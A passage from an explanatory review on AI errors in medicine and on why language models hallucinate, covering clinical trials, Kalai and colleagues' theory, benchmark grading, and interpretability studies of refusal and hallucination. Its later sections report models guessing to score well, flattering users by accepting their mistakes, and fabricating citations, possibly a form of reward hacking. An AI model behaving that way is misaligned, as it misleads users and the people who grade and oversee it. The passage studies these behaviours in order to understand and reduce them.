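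The course did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the flawed advice was worse than none. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases is unusual, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors respond to an error than of how often errors will mislead them in practice.

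Warnings may help doctors avoid relying on wrong answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Some may have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT, in which case a wrong green light could mislead them just as easily.

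### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a system made by itself. They built the system, CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease before answering and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

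The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven of the 46 improved and only one got worse. But when CORA and the doctor disagreed, the outcome depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported CORA.

| Before seeing CORA's answer | Good outcome | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
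| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a citation was usually sensible. CORA's answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the doctors thought a source supported it, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. But trusting citations misled the doctors when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

The last row of the table does not quite support the title's claim that AI leads to false reliance. That row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing. Doctors who were already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a source and to switch.

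The published counts also show how often doctors caught CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had initially been right in 48 of those, but kept the right answer in only 31 after seeing CORA's. In the other 44, they were wrong both before and after. About two-thirds of CORA's errors therefore ended in a wrong decision. The doctors were still more accurate overall with CORA because it was right seven times out of eight.

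### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI as a second check on clinicians' decisions. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it.

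*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, which had randomly given an AI decision-support tool to about half of its clinicians. Doctors who did not know about the tool reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

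OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Two doctors who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The reviewers saw only the notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool, so part of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

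A later trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the result was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

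These results are compatible. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who had the tool. But about 98 per cent of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped catch a baby's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

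In these clinics, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered 716 of those decisions unjustified.

The results may differ from those of the laboratory experiments partly because AI Consult comments on decisions the officer has already entered. Coaching can also change how people respond. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. That is good when most alerts are right, but the same pressure could make clinicians more likely to accept the few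 that are wrong.

### Why nobody knows how many patients have been harmed

Reports of harm come through several unconnected channels. Doctors publish case reports, journalists investigate products, and watchdogs such as Healthwatch England collect complaints. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and lists the bromide case. The OECD runs a monitor that draws on news articles. Its entry on AI Overviews, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The number of entries in such databases depends on press coverage as well as harm.

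Medical regulators collect reports about drugs and devices, but whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. General chatbots may fall outside these reporting systems even though people use them for medical advice.

Clinics can also keep their own records. At Penda, any staff member can report a safety concern. During the study by Korom and colleagues, staff filed seven reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the group without AI. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. In three cases it had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug to a patient in early pregnancy. Two patients died, one in each group, and the tool had produced red alerts for both. The clinician in the group without AI could not see the alerts, and it is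 unclear whether the clinician in the AI group saw them.

Such reports capture only a small share of errors. The published results imply that the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, but staff filed only five reports for about 19,000 of those visits. Most of the errors probably did no lasting harm, so one would expect fewer reports than errors, but the gap is so wide that a low number of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

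Harm at home is even harder to count. The man with bromide poisoning at first told doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and he described his experiment only as he recovered. If he had never mentioned ChatGPT, his records would have shown a rare poisoning with no link to AI. A person who stays at home because of a chatbot's reassuring answer may leave no record. Even when a patient mentions a chatbot, doctors may not have a copy of the conversation, and they can't know what the patient would have done without the chatbot.

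Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because they compare similar groups and count harms whether or not anyone suspects the AI caused them. But serious harm is rare in primary care. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

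## Why does training lead models to state falsehoods?

The most developed theory of hallucination attributes it to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text, and where that text doesn't settle a fact, the model produces plausible guesses. Post-training could teach it to decline to answer instead, but developers mostly judge their models by tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed this theory in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version, published in *Nature* that April.

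The claim about pretraining is proved mathematically under stated assumptions, while the claim about post-training is an argument from incentives with less direct evidence. Models also copy falsehoods from their training data, and some post-training methods seem to encourage false answers.

### Writing and recognising true statements

Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task than writing, which is labeling each statement in a large set of plausible ones as valid or invalid. Half are true statements from the training data, and half are false statements picked at random. They call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Any language model can be used for this task because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible false statements, a statement is labeled valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

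Their main theorem links this task to writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate in writing is the share of the model's own output that is false. V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Most factual questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so V/E is small. If δ is also small, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in labelling statements as valid or false.

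The factor of two arises because the test set is half true statements and half false ones. If the program accepts a false statement, the model gave that statement a probability above 1/E, but the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test set. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the labelling error rate. The program can also reject a true statement if the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements, taken together, as often as they occur in the text it imitates. True statements can account for only a little of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be false.

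A birthday that never appears in the training data is the extreme case. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the true one, and mislabels half of the test set. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 per cent.

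### Why calibration leads to errors

A model makes no errors if it answers every question with "I don't know" or only recites true sentences from its training data. The theorem allows for such models because both have a large δ. The proof therefore depends on showing that pretraining makes δ small.

Calibration here concerns how often a model produces a statement, not how confident it sounds. δ compares the share of the model's output made up of statements above the 1/E threshold with the share those same statements make up in the text it imitates. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, because a model that had learned nothing and gave every statement the same probability would meet it perfectly.

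Pretraining reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. If a model produces its high-probability statements less often than they appear in the training data, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the size of this mismatch, equals the rate at which the loss changes with that factor. If training has gone well, no such easy improvement remains, so δ must be close to zero.

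OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model, which had only been pretrained, was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training based on rewards, made it less so. Calibration is usually desirable, but a calibrated base model that has no basis for choosing among 365 dates will produce each about equally often.

### Facts that appear only once

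Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't infer one that was missing from its training data. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second theorem based on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

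The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that are of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the training examples each give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, about a fifth of later questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

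The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to a question (if this varies, the smallest number). Take 100 million examples, of which 20 million are singletons, and 364 wrong dates per person. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 2/364 = 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.0146.

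0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The model's error rate on birthday questions will therefore be at least 18 per cent minus the miscalibration term δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20 per cent in this example, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

The third term shrinks slowly as the data grow, and the theorem is useful only for large collections. The singleton rate is 20 per cent throughout the table.

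| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.708 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

With 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. This limit of the proof does not show that small collections are safe.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is slightly loose, because the theorem counts training examples rather than people. In the worked example, the other 80 million training examples might all concern one million famous people. Then 20 million of the 21 million people in the data would appear only once, but the bound would still be 18 per cent, because the theorem assumes that users ask about each person as often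 as the training data mention them. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect many more errors.

The other simplifying assumptions are that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the data take the form of questions with answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that the last is unrealistic, but argue that error rates would probably be even higher without it.

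### Why references don't fit

Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and models rarely get them wrong. By the same reasoning, models should rarely invent references. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the singleton theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and concluded that pretraining gives no statistical reason to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to articles and books.

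The *Nature* version discusses this mismatch. Few references should appear only once in the training data, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs and other papers cite them, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models store information, since a neural network records titles less reliably than a database would. Niimi's results are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4.1 began to reproduce papers much more accurately only at around 90 citations, so two or three mentions of a paper are probably far from enough.

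The first theorem covers errors caused by a poor model. Older language models called trigram models chose each word based only on the previous two. For "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the input to such a model is the same two words, "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

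Counting letters is a modern example. Models receive text as tokens, and DEEPSEEK may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in the word, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled it letter by letter and counted correctly.

The singleton theorem is a good account of invented birthdays and dissertation titles, but a weak one of fabricated scientific references. Attributing those references to "a poor model" explains little, because the theorem doesn't predict how often a particular network will garble the reference to a paper it has seen ten times.

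### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle remove all these errors by teaching a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. According to Kalai and colleagues, it fails to do so because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, answering earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing scores better on average however low the chance is. The same is true for a model with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

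To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, language models mark answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not change much while the main tests still favour guessing.

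The 2026 version shows how much accuracy a model loses by being cautious. It repeats the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
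| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini overtook the older model when it was told to guess. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. This would appear as an improvement on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy.

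These results show what the tests reward, but not that the rewards caused models to guess. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assert that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they did not compare models trained under different grading rules. Developers also design their own training rewards, so public benchmarks cannot be the only reason models guess. A developer can produce a more cautious model even while most public tests reward guessing. GPT-5-mini is one example, and Google's Gemini 4 models, which rarely give a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, are a stronger one.

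### A penalty stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. The table shows the result for a model that is 60 per cent sure.

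| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Decline |

The September 2025 text mistakenly gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, while the *Nature* version uses 3. With a penalty of 2, the model in the table should still decline to answer, but the break-even confidence would be two-thirds instead of three-quarters.

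Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The newer idea is to tell the model what the penalty is. The right penalty depends on the situation, and a model that suits one level of risk will do badly at another if it isn't given the penalty. Stating the penalty in the test could let a single model do well at every level.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined if they disagreed. The table gives average scores per question without and with this safeguard.

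| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

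The first column shows results from the usual way of testing. The check reduced wrong answers there but also lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. It helped every model in the other three columns.

The check worked differently in the third column. The instructions there told the models never to decline, so the check picked the better of the two answers. The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps because the model can adjust to it. Without the check, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it knew the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't.

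However, the models adjusted too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough if it estimates its own reliability poorly. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence target when they ask a question. A later section covers attempts to train models to decline.

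### An experimental check on singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the pretraining theory on models small enough to control completely. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, such as who starred in a film and who directed it, and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of monofacts (facts that appear only once) rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

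The theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons, so it does not imply a rise to 100 per cent. Miao and Kearns looked for the overall pattern and did not try to verify the exact formula. They found that the weight of each factor varied a good deal between models and datasets.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples). Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. For one model, T5-Small, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times towards the end of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40 per cent and calibration worsened, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The share of singletons hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that calibration itself affects hallucination. The repetition made the model overconfident about some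 facts, so it produced those more often and facts it had learned poorly less often.

The effect was weaker in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training cut their hallucinations by 8 to 10 per cent, but repeating them late made the problem worse. All the models were very small by current standards, and the facts were simple and artificial. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. If they were the reviewers, they would know the theory especially well but also have an interest in its success.

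### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that any model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver, which is a much stronger claim than Kalai and colleagues make. The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a function that always gives the right answer. It bases its conclusion on a proof that no computable model can learn every computable function.

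Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument, which lists all possible models and defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. Better training cannot prevent this, because the improved model is already on the list.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* concludes that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations by reasoning more carefully, and need outside help such as retrieval and human checks. This goes slightly beyond the proof, because a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable system, and the proof applies to it too.

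Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It responds "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with these, so it never states a falsehood. They also write in a summary for OpenAI's website that models can abstain when uncertain. Vempala said in a talk on this work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

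Much of this dispute is about how to define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the right answer, which would presumably include "I don't know". Under the definition in this reference, declining to answer is not a hallucination, so the database program is a valid counterexample. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable, assuming that a model faces an open world, which no fixed set of facts can cover. But even in an open world, a model could decline the questions it couldn't answer, provided it recognised them.

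The diagonal argument also does not show how often errors occur. It proves that every model fails on at least one input, which could be a question nobody would ever ask. Suzuki and colleagues make this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept the theorem but deny that it explains the errors people meet in practice. They seem to be right, since the theorem applies equally to country capitals and birthdays, yet models rarely get capitals wrong and often get birthdays wrong.

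The example that Kalai and colleagues give in their reply doesn't show that a chatbot could answer a wide range of questions without ever being wrong. A program that declines almost everything is safe but useless. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kalavasis and colleagues, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which finds that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. How good the compromise can be depends on whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, which the next section discusses.

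### False and unfamiliar training data

Several researchers regard Kalai and colleagues' theory as incomplete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents it as one of three complementary explanations, with the inevitability theorem and the effect of human raters' preferences. The theory also leaves aside falsehoods in the training data, which models sometimes repeat.

Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and cite a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Alber and colleagues among the evidence. That paper found that medical language models are vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants false material in the training data. Accidental errors in the data can have a similar effect, which is how Google explained Med-Gemini's "basilar ganglia". The thousands of invented references now in print may also end up in the training data of future models.

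A model that has read the same false claim many times may repeat it consistently, so comparing two of its answers would not expose the error, as it might with a guessed birthday. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues.

Post-training can also add errors if its example answers contain facts that the model has not learned. Kalai and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. Miao and Kearns cite a study by Kang and colleagues in which unfamiliar fine-tuning examples also led to more hallucination. A likely reason is that such examples reward the model for giving specific answers it has no basis for, and it learns to do the same with other questions. Adding knowledge to a model in this way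 may therefore make it less reliable on other topics.

### Answers that please the rater

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This method has reduced hallucinations overall, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the techniques that work. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research by Sharma and colleagues which found that people prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore earn a higher rating by accepting a user's mistake than by correcting it.

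Post-training could help explain why GPT-5 accepted most of the invented medical details it was shown unless the prompt included a warning. Pretraining could have the same effect, though, and telling their effects apart would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

Naboulsi (2026) made such a comparison for references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An answer with references looks well supported, and a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell real ones from fake ones, so training might reward fabrication. Naboulsi points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but do not separate them by experiment.

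Naboulsi preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and methods before collecting data. It used three open models (two Tülu 3 models and OLMo 2) at four stages: after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and in final form. These 12 versions answered 900 questions on US court cases, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no real work to cite. Every question came in several forms, including a plain one and one that asked for at least two citations. A program looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search checked those the program could not confirm.

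The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation. Naboulsi later added three more versions, including a base model from another family, Qwen2.5.

| Versions | Plain question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models (original 12 versions) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models (original 12 versions) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base models (all 15 versions) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
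| Post-trained models (all 15 versions) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations roughly doubled the rate in post-trained models. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The rate was 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for citations, so length was not the main cause.

The low fabrication rates for base models do not mean that they are more honest, because an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication. The original three base models cited any work in only 5 to 21 per cent of their answers, compared with 76 to 84 per cent for the final versions. The Qwen2.5 base model did cite works often, and its rate rose from 48 to 72 per cent when the question asked for citations, much as in post-trained models.

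Fabrication rose steeply during post-training. For obscure works, the estimated rate went from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent in the final versions. Most of the rise happened in the first stage, in which the models imitate example answers and receive no rewards, so reward hacking can't directly explain that part. The examples may have taught the models to give references whether or not they knew any, which would resemble the effect of fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

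The rise was not steepest for obscure works, although Naboulsi had also predicted that it would be, because the incentive to invent a reference is strongest there. With 12 versions, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15, the chance was 83 per cent, and the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless rater would favour the post-trained models. He trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. The program chose the post-trained model's answer in 86 per cent of pairs, but in only 52 per cent, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. A rater who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward fabrication, because the models that fabricate more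 also cite more.

The percentages are uncertain. Naboulsi alone checked a sample of 150 citations by hand. In that sample, the automated system caught 78 per cent of the fabricated citations, and 78 per cent of the citations it flagged as fabricated were. The models had between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model, so the rates may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

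Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that always complies with a request for two citations will invent them when it knows none, even if no reward favoured fake citations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, some of which depend on whether the cited works exist.

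## Can a false answer be detected from the model itself?

Some false answers can be detected from the model itself. A model's internal activity often differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and an invented answer often changes when the model answers the same question again. Detectors that use either sign do better than chance, but they miss many errors, especially those the model repeats every time.

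Most of the studies below score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Why Claude declines, and why it sometimes doesn't

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one such sign inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of part of the model from 30 million "features", which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with particular concepts, such as Texas or basketball. They used the copy to infer which features might influence which others, then tested the explanation by altering those features in the original model.

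When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When the same model continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features activates for any question, so Claude declines by default. A question about Michael Jordan also activates features for familiar names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball".

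To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the known-answer features while Claude processed the Batkin question. The "can't answer" features weakened, and Claude named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer summary, reports that the researchers could make Claude answer "chess" quite consistently. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude produce words such as "Underspecified". The wording of the questions had not changed, so these results are much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

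The same mechanism can produce a false reference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although Claude had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude also declined to name a paper by Karpathy. This might help explain why invented references in published papers tend to name well-known researchers.

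The explanation is incomplete. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Recognising a name is not knowing the answer

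In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist. Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" also activated the second feature.

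Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every question in a test set. It even declined a question about a famous player. The effect was weaker in the larger models. The feature also reduced the flow of information from the name to later parts of the computation, so the model retrieved fewer facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in models that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal.

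A signal about a name is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a drug and still have no basis for stating its dose in kidney failure. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicted wrong answers directly. The best one in a small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73, but it also responded to news text about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation".

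### Are there hallucination neurons?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of false answers in individual neurons, the small units that do part of a model's computation. They trained a simple classifier to tell right from wrong answers to trivia questions, and it needed fewer than 0.1 per cent of the neurons. On biomedical questions, which it had not seen in training, it classified 66 to 76 per cent of answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 53 to 67 per cent when using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, its accuracy ranged from 43 to 97 per cent.

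Amplifying these neurons made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. That would fit the medical tests in which a user mentioned an invented disease and the model elaborated on it.

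Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, repeated the work in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They reported an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions for Gemma 3 and 0.96 for MedGemma, its medical version. These scores overstate how well the method detects false answers, because the team removed doubtful cases by keeping only questions that a model had answered correctly all ten times or never, and counted refusals as wrong answers.

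Of the 22 neurons that the classifier picked in Gemma 3, 19 were closely correlated with others it had not picked, so a different selection might have worked about as well. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers apparently lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The activity of the chosen neurons may be useful for detecting errors, but there is little sign that removing them would make a model more truthful.

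### Probes on unfamiliar topics

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is true. Trivia questions are easy to label, so developers would like to train a probe on them and then use it for all other tasks. How well this works depends on how similar the new task is to answering trivia questions.

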